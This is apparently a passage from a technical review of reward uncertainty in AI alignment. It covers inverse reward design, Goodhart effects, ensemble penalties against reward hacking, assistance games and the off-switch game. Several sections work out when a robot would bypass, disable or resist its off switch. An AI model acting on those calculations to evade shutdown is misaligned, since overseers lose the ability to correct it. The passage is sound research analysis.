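A conflict between two sources of evidence about a reward function can reveal a bad model of the designer, but ordinary Bayesian updating handles such conflicts poorly. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. If each source strongly favours its own answer, every candidate reward function looks improbable, and the posterior may be meaningless. They propose spreading probability over reward functions whose behaviour lies between the two, which makes the posterior less informative but lets the robot keep its options open and ask Alice what she wants.

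The robot can also be wrong about which options the designer considered. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats proxies, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, and uses the same exponential formula for all of them. For proxies, the robot has to guess that set. If Alice copied the grass penalty from a template and never thought of leaving it out, her proxy is no evidence about grass, but a robot that assumes she compared both options still becomes 89% confident.

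*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied this kind of mistake using demonstrations instead of proxies. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of wrong choice set tested, but one type caused very large losses in a few cases. A robot can even infer the opposite of the truth. In a separate example, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a route through lava, and the robot inferred badly wrong rewards from it.

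Missing features are harder to detect. Lavaland's harder versions were solvable because lava changed the 50 numbers that the robot saw. If its sensors reported lava as dirt, every candidate reward function would give lava the same reward as dirt, and the posterior over lava's reward would be too narrow. Assuming the wrong form for the reward function can also make the posterior too narrow. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes that researchers often make rewards a weighted sum of features to keep inference manageable. Mindermann and colleagues tested a robot that made this assumption when the true reward also depended on combinations of features. The robot became confident but still performed badly in new environments.

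The method also needs an accurate record of the training environment. Suppose the records wrongly list the map with the lava shortcut as one that Alice tested. Her proxy has no lava penalty, so it would have sent the robot across the lava there, and the robot infers that she approved of this behaviour. Its estimate of the probability that lava is harmful falls from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 400. Even the cautious planner would probably cross the lava, because a sample of a few dozen reward functions would probably contain none that penalise it. Leaving out a map that Alice did test usually makes the robot more careful than necessary.

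A company that tests household robots in a warehouse of mock living rooms, an example Hadfield-Menell gave on AXRP, has such a record. If the relevant environment is instead the one a designer imagined while writing the reward, the robot has to guess what that environment was.

### Recent work and automated reward design

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps parts of this approach but often drops the full posterior over true rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with the human-written proxy and asks people to compare the behaviour it produces with that of a reference policy. The method then corrects the proxy only where the proxy wrongly gives high reward. This needs less feedback if the proxy is mostly right, but people have to see the bad behaviour before they can correct it.

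*IR³* (2026) infers the reward implicit in a language model's behaviour after training on human feedback. It trains a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set whose other answers come from the original model. The normalising constant cancels in this comparison, which removes the main computational obstacle. However, many reward functions still fit the same behaviour.

Language models now also write reward functions themselves. *RDA* (2026) describes the task as finding a reward function whose trained policy best matches an instruction, such as a text or a video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods that do this in a loop. A model writes several reward functions as code, trains a policy on each, evaluates the results and revises the code. (Confusingly, researchers abbreviate both iterative and inverse reward design as IRD.)

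Most of the methods it compares select reward functions by a benchmark score, and a high score did not guarantee good behaviour even in training. On one set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two raters, both authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. If another robot applied inverse reward design to a reward function selected this way, it would learn what the benchmark rewards rather than what the patient wants.

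Having a person watch the videos might not have helped, because force is hard to see. The raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient.

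## Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

A robot that uses inverse reward design has a posterior over true rewards, but it has to choose one policy. The standard rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the candidate reward functions. If the robot will learn nothing more about the reward, this rule uses only the mean of the posterior, as in the flat example.

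### Averaging the candidates

The proof is short. Write η(s) for a policy's discounted visits to state s, and P(R) for the probability of reward function R. Then

Σ_R P(R) Σ_s η(s)R(s) = Σ_s η(s) Σ_R P(R)R(s).

The left side is the policy's expected return. The inner sum on the right is the mean reward of state s, so the right side is the policy's value under the mean reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both.

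The equation holds only because η is the same whichever reward function is true. If the policy can respond to evidence about the reward, the robot's visits depend on what it learns, and the equation no longer holds. It also fails if the environment varies with the reward, for instance if delicate papers on the study floor would also jam the robot's wheels.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three outcomes, and its proxy has a 60% chance of being the true reward:

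| Outcome | Reward 1 (60%, also the proxy) | Reward 2 (40%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that optimises the proxy picks A, which has an average reward of −2. An agent that optimises the mean reward picks B, which has an average of 7.6. If the agent could find out the true reward before choosing, it would pick A under reward 1 and B under reward 2, for an average of 8.8.

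The distribution was useful here, since B is worth 9.6 more than A on average, but an ordinary agent given the rewards −2, 7.6 and 0 would have behaved the same way. That agent would also behave the same way if B were worth either 1,007.6 or −992.4 with equal probability, because the average would still be 7.6.

The mean reward is therefore another proxy, and the results about proxies apply to it. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that it almost always forms a hackable pair with the true reward if the agent can randomise freely. In the example, the mean reward ranks B above A, which is the wrong order if reward 1 is true. A designer who averages over good candidates with sensible probabilities will usually get a better proxy than one who picks a single candidate.

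### When one-sided behaviour is optimal

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that a robot almost equally unsure between two rewards should often pursue one of them rather than divide its efforts. His example is a robot on a row of three squares that can move one square or stay put each turn. One candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left candidate and 49.9% to the right, and it can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, just as if it were certain of the left candidate.

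Although this looks like a Goodhart failure, Armstrong points out that someone who wanted only turns on the right could have agreed to the robot's rule before knowing which candidate was likelier. They would have a reason to object only after learning the probabilities. Before that, they have an even chance of getting all the turns, so they expect half of them. A robot that shared its time equally would also give them half, minus the turns it wasted crossing the middle square.

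The argument assumes that the two candidates are alike in every other way, and Armstrong is mainly interested in how real cases differ. For example, optimising the most likely candidate can produce a different policy from optimising the mean, as it does with A and B. Both produce the same policy in the row of squares, because the two ends are equally easy to reach and any turn spent at one end can't be spent at the other. A designer who always optimises the most likely candidate will sometimes get the equivalent of A.

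A more serious difference is that the true reward may tend to get a low probability. People's preferences are probably complicated, and learning methods often favour simple explanations, so the true reward is less likely than simpler candidates to be rated most probable. In the extreme case, it isn't among the candidates. Armstrong calls this probably the most important problem in the area, and averaging does nothing to solve it.

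Candidates can also differ in how much reward they offer. If a candidate with 1% probability offers 1,000 and one with 99% probability offers 5, the agent pursues the unlikely one, because its expected reward is 10 rather than 4.95. Among many candidates, a few will offer enormous rewards in strange, unforeseen situations, and the agent will put its effort into those. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. Putting all the candidates on the same scale prevents this, but every method of doing so introduces some distortion, as rescaling did in the flat.

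Now suppose that returns diminish, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(1 + log n) instead of 1. The reward is about 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong finds that the best policy now keeps returning to both ends forever, whatever the discount factor, as long as both candidates have nonzero probability. If the robot is 90% sure of the left candidate and we ignore the journey, a first turn on the right has a higher expected reward than another turn on the left after about 3,000 turns on the left.

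This hedging comes from the diminishing returns in the rewards, not from the uncertainty. If the state records how many turns the robot has spent on each square, the mean reward is still a single reward function, and an agent certain of it would go back and forth in the same way. Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain part of the fear of Goodhart's law. People know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both, but the examples they analyse usually have linear rewards, which can't represent this.

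Even with linear rewards, the robot will choose a compromise if its average reward is high enough. Armstrong adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 per turn under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right. Its average reward is 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot prefers it. In a different version, the added square gives 1.5 under the left candidate and −0.1 under the right. Its average reward is 0.70, so the robot chooses it and does slight harm if the right candidate is true.

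Armstrong first described the harmful version as a negative-sum interaction, but corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that its payoffs add up to more than those of the good compromise (1.4 against 1.2). Armstrong now argues that the shape of the boundary of achievable trade-offs is what matters. A small error in the probabilities changes the policy only slightly if the boundary is rounded, but if it is flat, the same error can move the robot from one extreme to the other, as happens when the probabilities are around 50%.

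Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the whole argument is about agents that cannot learn about the reward. He said that an agent that can learn should almost always do so rather than optimise the likeliest or the mean reward, and Armstrong agreed. Even in the row of squares, knowing the true reward would nearly double what the robot earns, from 0.501 to 1 a turn.

### Goodhart's law as overestimation

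Armstrong's defence of averaging assumes good probabilities. *AISC team report* (2023), from AI Safety Camp, works out what an agent gains when its probabilities are exactly right. Suppose each action's proxy score is its true value plus an error that averages zero. The score of an action chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest score is too high on average, because a high score is partly luck. If two actions are both worth 0 and each has an error of +1 or −1, decided by its own coin toss, the higher score averages 0.5, so an agent that relies on it overestimates its reward by that much on average.

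A Bayesian agent instead gives each action its posterior mean, which is the expected true value given all the scores. Let m(a) be the posterior mean of action a, V(a) its true value, and a* the action with the highest posterior mean. Once the agent has seen the scores, a* is settled, and its expected true value is m(a*) by definition. Averaging over all the scores the agent might have seen gives

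E[V(a*)] = E[m(a*)].

The agent therefore gets, on average, the reward it expected. Its choices may still turn out badly, but it could not have chosen better with the information it had. Some people describe this as Bayes beating Goodhart.

With normally distributed errors, as in the goal-plus-noise example, this correction lowers the forecast but doesn't change the ranking of the actions. With other error distributions, it can change which action the agent chooses. In one of the AISC examples, true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and some scores are much noisier than others, but the agent can't tell which. A fairly high score is then evidence of a good action, but a very high score is mostly evidence of a noisy measurement, so the posterior mean falls back towards 0. The agent therefore does best by choosing an action with a moderately high score. In another example, the errors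 cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases.

An agent with a wrong prior, or the wrong model of the errors, doesn't have the correct posterior mean. It maximises its own estimate, which is a proxy for the correct one, and picking the highest estimate again favours actions that the agent has overestimated. The AISC team simulated a mixture of safe actions, whose scores follow their true values closely, and unsafe actions, whose scores are mostly noise. The unsafe actions caused true value to fall at the very highest scores. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could avoid the problem, but an agent with a wrong prior lacks that kind of knowledge. Giving the agent a further distribution over possible priors doesn't solve the problem, because that distribution can also be wrong.

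Abram Demski raised this difficulty earlier in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, and retracted a claim from *Embedded Agency* that Bayes' rule defeats the regressional mechanism. Demski asks why an average of several nearly correct reward functions would be safe to optimise hard if a single one is not. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but it would differ from a single function only in degree.

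Demski thinks calibration does more to prevent overestimates than Bayes' rule does. An agent is calibrated if its estimates aren't systematically too high or too low. A Bayesian agent can be uncalibrated when all its hypotheses are wrong, and may keep overestimating through a long series of disappointments. But calibration depends on experience, so it offers little protection against extreme scores that the agent has rarely seen.

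The true reward can also have a substantial probability and still not affect the final choice. Suppose every candidate reward function ranges from 0 to 1, and the true reward has probability w. One outcome is worth 0 under the true reward and 1 under all the others, and a second outcome is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the others. An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the first outcome, which has no true value, whenever w is below one half.

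Demski expects real cases to be milder, because candidates that explain the same evidence tend to assign similar values to many outcomes. If the truly good outcome is also worth 0.9 under the other candidates, the agent chooses it once w exceeds about 9%. In a reply, Armstrong added that the true reward is better protected if it drops steeply when something essential is lost. Both points are reasonable assumptions about which candidates the designer has included, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee them.

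### Planning for the worst case

A designer who distrusts the probabilities can drop them and keep only the set of candidates. The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest return under any candidate is highest, much as the cautious robot did when it avoided the lava. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

max_π min_{R ∈ 𝓡} J_R(π),

where 𝓡 is the set of candidates and J_R(π) is the policy's value under R. A natural choice for 𝓡 is a ball, containing every reward function within some distance of an estimated one. Liu and colleagues extend the rule to goals that are not linear in the visits, such as exploring an environment as evenly as possible, and give algorithms that provably converge to a point where small changes no longer help. They also show that reinforcement learning with safety limits is a special case, in which the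 worst case sets the price for breaking each limit. The designer still has to choose the size of the ball.

Karwowski and colleagues use an angle instead of a distance when they search all policies for the best worst case. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy and has the same length, the search maximises

proxy return − tan θ × (length of the proxy) × (length of the perpendicular visits).

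The perpendicular visits are the part of the visit distribution at right angles to the proxy's direction. They add nothing to the proxy return, but they could greatly reduce the true return if the true reward has a component in the opposite direction. In the triangle with idling, work and shortcuts, the method chooses an equal mixture of work and shortcuts for any θ above 14°, the same mixture that early stopping reaches.

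The average return given up by the worst-case rule can depend on a single number. In the original example, B's worst return is 7, so the rule picks B, which also has the highest average return. If reward 2 gave B a return of −1 instead, B would still have the highest average, now 4.4, but the rule would pick C and get 0. It would pick C even if reward 2 had a probability of one in a million, in which case A would average almost 10.

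The trouble arises partly because the rule compares returns with zero. We could instead compare each return with the best possible return under the same candidate reward, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. With −1 for B, B falls short by 2 under reward 1 and by 1 under reward 2, while C falls short by 10 under reward 1.

| Rule | Choice if reward 2 pays 7 for B | Choice if reward 2 pays −1 for B |
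|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | A | A |
| Highest mean reward | B | B |
| Highest worst-case return | B | C |
| Smallest worst-case shortfall | B | B |

Using shortfalls also removes the problem of arbitrary constants that affected the first cautious planner for inverse reward design, because adding 100 to every outcome under one candidate reward function doesn't change the shortfalls. Multiplying a candidate by 100 still changes its shortfalls.

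Worst-case methods in inverse reinforcement learning also use shortfalls. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) contrasts them with methods that arbitrarily pick one reward function that fits the demonstrations, and with methods that minimise the average shortfall under a prior. It places Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the average-case group. Minimising the average shortfall is equivalent to maximising expected return under the mean reward, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the best possible return under each candidate.

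Armstrong objects to all worst-case rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) because a minimum ignores trade-offs. If one essential thing is already below an acceptable level, an agent that looks only at the minimum will give up nearly all of the others for a tiny chance of improving it. A designer with a good reason to think that the minimum would work better can include that reason in the distribution, for example by giving the loss of anything essential a large penalty under the relevant candidates.

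A standard result from game theory supports part of this argument. Under mild conditions, the worst-case policy is also an optimal policy for some distribution over the same candidates, the one least favourable to the agent. With −1 for B, that distribution assigns probability 1 to reward 2. Choosing the worst-case rule is therefore equivalent to choosing a very pessimistic belief, and it is fair to ask whether anyone holds it.

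Planning for the worst case is sometimes reasonable. A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagines an opponent who lays landmines where a vehicle is most likely to hit them. If the driver can't predict the opponent's choice in any other way, the driver should plan for the worst placement, because the opponent was trying to find it. Most mistakes in reward functions aren't like this, since nobody chose them to do harm.

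Demski suggests randomising against opponents, with quantilisation as a promising example. A quantiliser starts from an ordinary distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of it. If that fraction is 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. In the earlier example of a language model whose worst answer had the highest proxy reward, full optimisation made the model give that answer every time. A 10% quantiliser would give it only 20% of the time and the best answer otherwise, and average quality would rise from 0.74 to 0.8. Quantilisation requires no information about which scores are wrong, but ordinary behaviour must be reasonably safe.

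### Ensembles and variance penalties

Developers of language models rarely have an explicit distribution over reward functions. They commonly train an ensemble of separate reward models instead, and treat disagreement among the models as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods, introduced by Coste and colleagues in 2024, for combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Coste's team found that the last two, which are more pessimistic, reduced reward hacking.

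Suppose five reward models all give a plain answer a score of 2. Four of them give a bolder answer 4, and the fifth gives it −4. The bolder answer has the higher average, 2.4, but a much lower minimum. The sample variance of its scores is 12.8, so a penalty of 0.04 per unit of variance is enough to rank it below the plain answer.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution p of an answer's reward with a worse distribution q, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

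min_q { E_q[r] + β KL(q‖p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation on the right is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, and the exact formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. For the bolder answer, the exact formula and the normal approximation give:

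| β | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −4.0 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −10.4 |

At β = 0.5 the approximation is far below −4, although none of the five models scored the answer below −4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default, because small ensembles provide too little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 70%.

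Uncertainty alone does not require a rational agent to apply the formula's penalty of σ²/(2β), or any other penalty. The usual training objective for language models is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The divergence doesn't depend on the reward, so by the linearity result, averaging this objective over p replaces the reward with its mean, μ. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that produces a bonus instead, μ + σ²/(2β). It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal, and averaging an exponential favours answers that might be excellent. The penalty comes entirely from assuming an adversary, and its size is also a choice. The paper uses the same β for the adversary and for the drift of the language model only for simplicity.

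An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five models have learned to score long answers highly, they will all give a high score to a long, empty one, and the variance penalty will be close to zero. Eisenstein's team found such shared failures in 2024, according to Hahami and colleagues. Eisenstein's team also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar. The training data can also make the models' confidence misleading. If 51% of people prefer the winning answer in one comparison and 99% do in another, a dataset that records only the winner will show no difference between the two. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording the strength of each preference.

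### Testing an uncertainty discount

Their paper is theoretical, but Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests a related penalty in simulation. The agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 10 and several traps, which the proxy rewards but the true reward penalises. It keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. Before choosing an action, it divides the average estimate by

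1 + λ(½ × disagreement among estimates + ½ × disagreement among annotators),

where λ sets the strength of the discount.

On a 10 by 10 grid with three traps, an ordinary agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average in the last 100 episodes, and Singha's cautious agent visited them 274 times, a fall of 93.6%. The average observed reward dropped from 165.87 to 1.23. Some drop was intended, because the traps supplied most of that reward. But reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so with an average of 1.23 it is unclear how often the cautious agent reached it. In another grid test, Singha reports the true return, which improved greatly, from −19.8 to −4.0, but remained negative.

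In the same test, measuring uncertainty helped little unless the agent also discounted for it. The ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits. Versions that tracked disagreement but did not discount for it still made between 13.5 and 14.8, as we would expect from the linearity result, because the average of five estimates is itself an estimate. Discounting for disagreement among annotators reduced the visits to 9, discounting for disagreement among the estimates reduced them to 4, and doing both brought them close to zero.

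These results probably overstate how well the method works. Singha programmed one annotator to rate the traps erratically, so disagreement was high at the traps by design. If real annotators were all fooled by the same trap, disagreement would not reveal it. Division also has the wrong effect on negative values. An uncertain action with an average estimate of −10 scores −2 after division by 5, so it beats an action that is certain to be worth −3.

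### Several attempts instead of one

Where a person can choose among several outputs, uncertainty about the reward is a reason for variety instead of caution. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that standard training on a distribution over rewards often produces average, unspecialised behaviour. They propose drawing n outputs from the policy and counting only the best one under each candidate reward function:

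E_R[ max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ)) ].

The maximum makes this objective non-linear, so the distribution can no longer be replaced by its mean. Suppose a user who asks for a poem wants a serious one with probability 60% and a funny one with probability 40%. A system that maximises the mean reward always writes serious poems, so it has a 60% chance of satisfying the user however many it writes. If the system draws two poems independently and only the better one counts, the best policy writes a serious poem 60% of the time, which raises the chance of satisfying the user to 76%. GX-Chen and colleagues prove a more general version for m equally likely candidates, each with its own single right output. For any number of draws above one, the only optimal policy gives each of those outputs a probability of 1/m.

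The objective assumes that someone can recognise the better output and that the other one does no harm. For the original A, B and C with two draws, it favours a policy that picks A 10% of the time and B otherwise. That policy is worth 7.72 if a person who knows the true reward chooses between the draws. If the system acts on a single draw, the same policy is worth 6.64, less than the 7.6 from always choosing B.

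## Learning the reward later: deference and side effects

An agent that can learn the true reward before it acts can do better than one that optimises the mean reward, which is why the average in the example with outcomes A, B and C rose from 7.6 to 8.8. The chance to learn also gives the agent a reason to let people correct it, because a correction is evidence about the reward, and to avoid breaking things before it has learned the reward, because the true reward may depend on them.

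### Assistance games

An assistance game is an MDP with two players, a person and a robot. At the start, a parameter θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees its value. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ). A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern's team, whose "hidden-goal MDPs" treated the person as part of the environment instead of as a player.

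The robot aims to get reward for the person rather than to copy the person's desires. A robot that watched someone drink coffee every morning and adopted their reward function would want coffee itself. In an assistance game, it would learn to make coffee for them.

Since both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49 in the earlier paperclip example, staples are slightly more valuable, and the person's two items are worth 1.02 if both are staples and 1 if there is one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later. In the best pair of policies, the person does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task,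 in which robots learned better reward estimates from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that simply maximised the person's immediate reward.

These games are hard to solve. The 2016 paper showed that each one is equivalent to a single-agent problem with hidden information (a partially observable MDP, or POMDP), but that problem has an enormous number of actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. Most experiments still used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer until *AssistanceZero*, which works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

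*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interactions in which the person's goal keeps changing, and gives efficient algorithms that the two players can run separately. It measures regret against a fraction α of the reward the best joint policy in hindsight would have received, so if α is below 1, low regret guarantees only that fraction of the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* keeps the usual assumption that both players know the prior. The person can then work out what the robot believes after every move, which few real users could do.

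### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person. It can announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the robot's belief to two values. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, it gets 4 when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 2.4.

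A robot that used only the mean reward would value the plan at 0.4 and act. Waiting is worth 2 more than acting because the person's decision depends on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If lightning operated the switch instead, stopping the robot half the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

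People are less reliable than the perfect judge and more reliable than lightning. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

This is more than 0.4 as long as e is below about 0.45, so the robot should defer even to someone who is only slightly better than a coin toss. A fixed error rate is crude, however. In the original paper, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

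σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

An agent has more reason to wait for a human's decision when it is unsure whether an action is good or bad, and more reason to decide alone when it is confident either way. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the right action is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

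The result does not depend much on these particular distributions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the robot use machine learning to estimate the person's preferences from messages. When the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

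### Obedience and wrong models

Milli and colleagues ask whether a robot should always defer to a person. In their model, the person gives an order at each step, and the robot either obeys or does what it infers the person really wants. They prove that with a correct model, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better if the person makes mistakes, and all of this gain comes from the orders it disobeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best.

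*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes disagreement about whether this is desirable. Milli and colleagues treat it as a benefit that depends on a good model, while Carey treats it as a danger because models contain errors. In the example, a robot that gave the −5 outcome a probability of zero would expect 4 from acting and at most 4 from waiting. Any chance of human error would then make waiting worse, and if the person reached for the switch, the robot would take it for a mistake. The error in the model would therefore remove the robot's reason to respect the off switch, which programmers install partly to deal with their own errors.

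Carey therefore wants robots to follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance assuming only that one small, verified module works, not that the entire prior and reward formula are correct. Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot a richer model than it needs. In their simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model and still learned the right preferences, while robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little.

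Milli and colleagues also describe a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether the reward function that best explains that order alone would also have led it to obey. If its model is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes, so if the answer is often no, the robot should keep obeying. The check improved results for robots with missing features, but it relies on the robot picking the best-fitting reward function and ignoring its prior. They don't know of an equally simple check for a fully Bayesian robot.

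### Fully updated deference

A robot can also lose its reason to defer by learning. *Problem of fully updated deference*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a robot that is unsure of its goal and knows that people are better informed would do even better to learn the goal by observing them than to obey them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer.

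The off-switch example shows how quickly the incentive shrinks:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 3.991 | 3.996 | 0.12% |

In the last row, the robot would bypass anyone who makes more than about one mistake in 800 decisions.

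A robot that has correctly learned what people want may still need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know a fact about the world that the robot lacks. More seriously, the robot may be confident and wrong, like the earlier robot whose candidate reward functions did not include the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to listen to people about that, but not about whether to make paperclips.

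The reply therefore works only if the robot's model includes the truth, and the switch is most needed when it doesn't. Yudkowsky's problem and Carey's are closely related. Uncertainty about the reward makes a robot easier to correct while it is still learning, but offers little protection against an error that remains after it has finished learning.

The robot might be able to learn whether the plan is good from a source other than the person with the switch. If that source has a 5% error rate, disabling the switch, learning from the source and then deciding is worth 2.18, while waiting for a person with a 10% error rate is worth 1.96. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the only source of evidence, which they list as a limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else the robot can get information, as well as on how well calibrated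 its beliefs are.

Private information causes a similar problem. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber's team showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that such information can lead even a robot with the right goal to resist shutdown. For example, the robot may have read a test result showing that a plan is good, and expect a person who hasn't seen the result to stop the plan.

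Some researchers try to get deference without relying on uncertainty. They call an agent corrigible if, among other things, it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it and doesn't manipulate its programmers. *Human Control* (2023) takes this definition from Soares and colleagues. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves corrigibility in a version of the partially observable game by ranking several objectives in strict order, so that a lower one matters only when options score equally on the higher ones. Part of the construction checks whether an off command would turn the agent off. This approach is closer to what Carey asked for, but the designers have to define deference correctly instead of deriving it from what people want.

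### When the true reward arrives later

Correcting a robot's reward function doesn't undo damage the robot did under the old one, such as smashing a vase. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this problem as an assistance game in which the person reveals the entire true reward function at a random time, and the agent learns nothing about it before then. The paper compares the agent to an empty restaurant, where the staff don't know what the next customer will order but can prepare for a range of likely orders.

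Suppose the person reveals the reward at step t. Until then the agent has no new evidence, so we can replace the distribution with its mean. After that, the agent follows the best policy for whichever reward function it has been told, and from the state it has reached, this is worth the average optimal value, V*. (V* is closely related to POWER.) Its expected return for a given t is the average of

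R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*(sₜ),

where R̄ is the mean reward. If there is a fixed chance p that the reveal comes at any given step, the agent is still waiting after i steps with probability (1 − p)ⁱ. Averaging over t then gives an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV*(s).

The agent should therefore balance the mean reward against its ability to serve whichever goal it turns out to have. An ordinary MDP is also much easier to solve than a general POMDP.

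Suppose a robot can take a fast route that breaks a vase on the first trip, or a slower detour that avoids it. The mean reward is 1 per step on the fast route and 0.8 on the detour. V* is 12 with the vase broken and 18 with it intact, because some candidate reward functions involve the vase. If p is the chance per step of learning the true reward, the detour is better when 6p > 0.2(1 − p), or when p is above about 3%. The robot should therefore take the detour if it expects to learn the true reward within about 31 steps, and the fast route otherwise.

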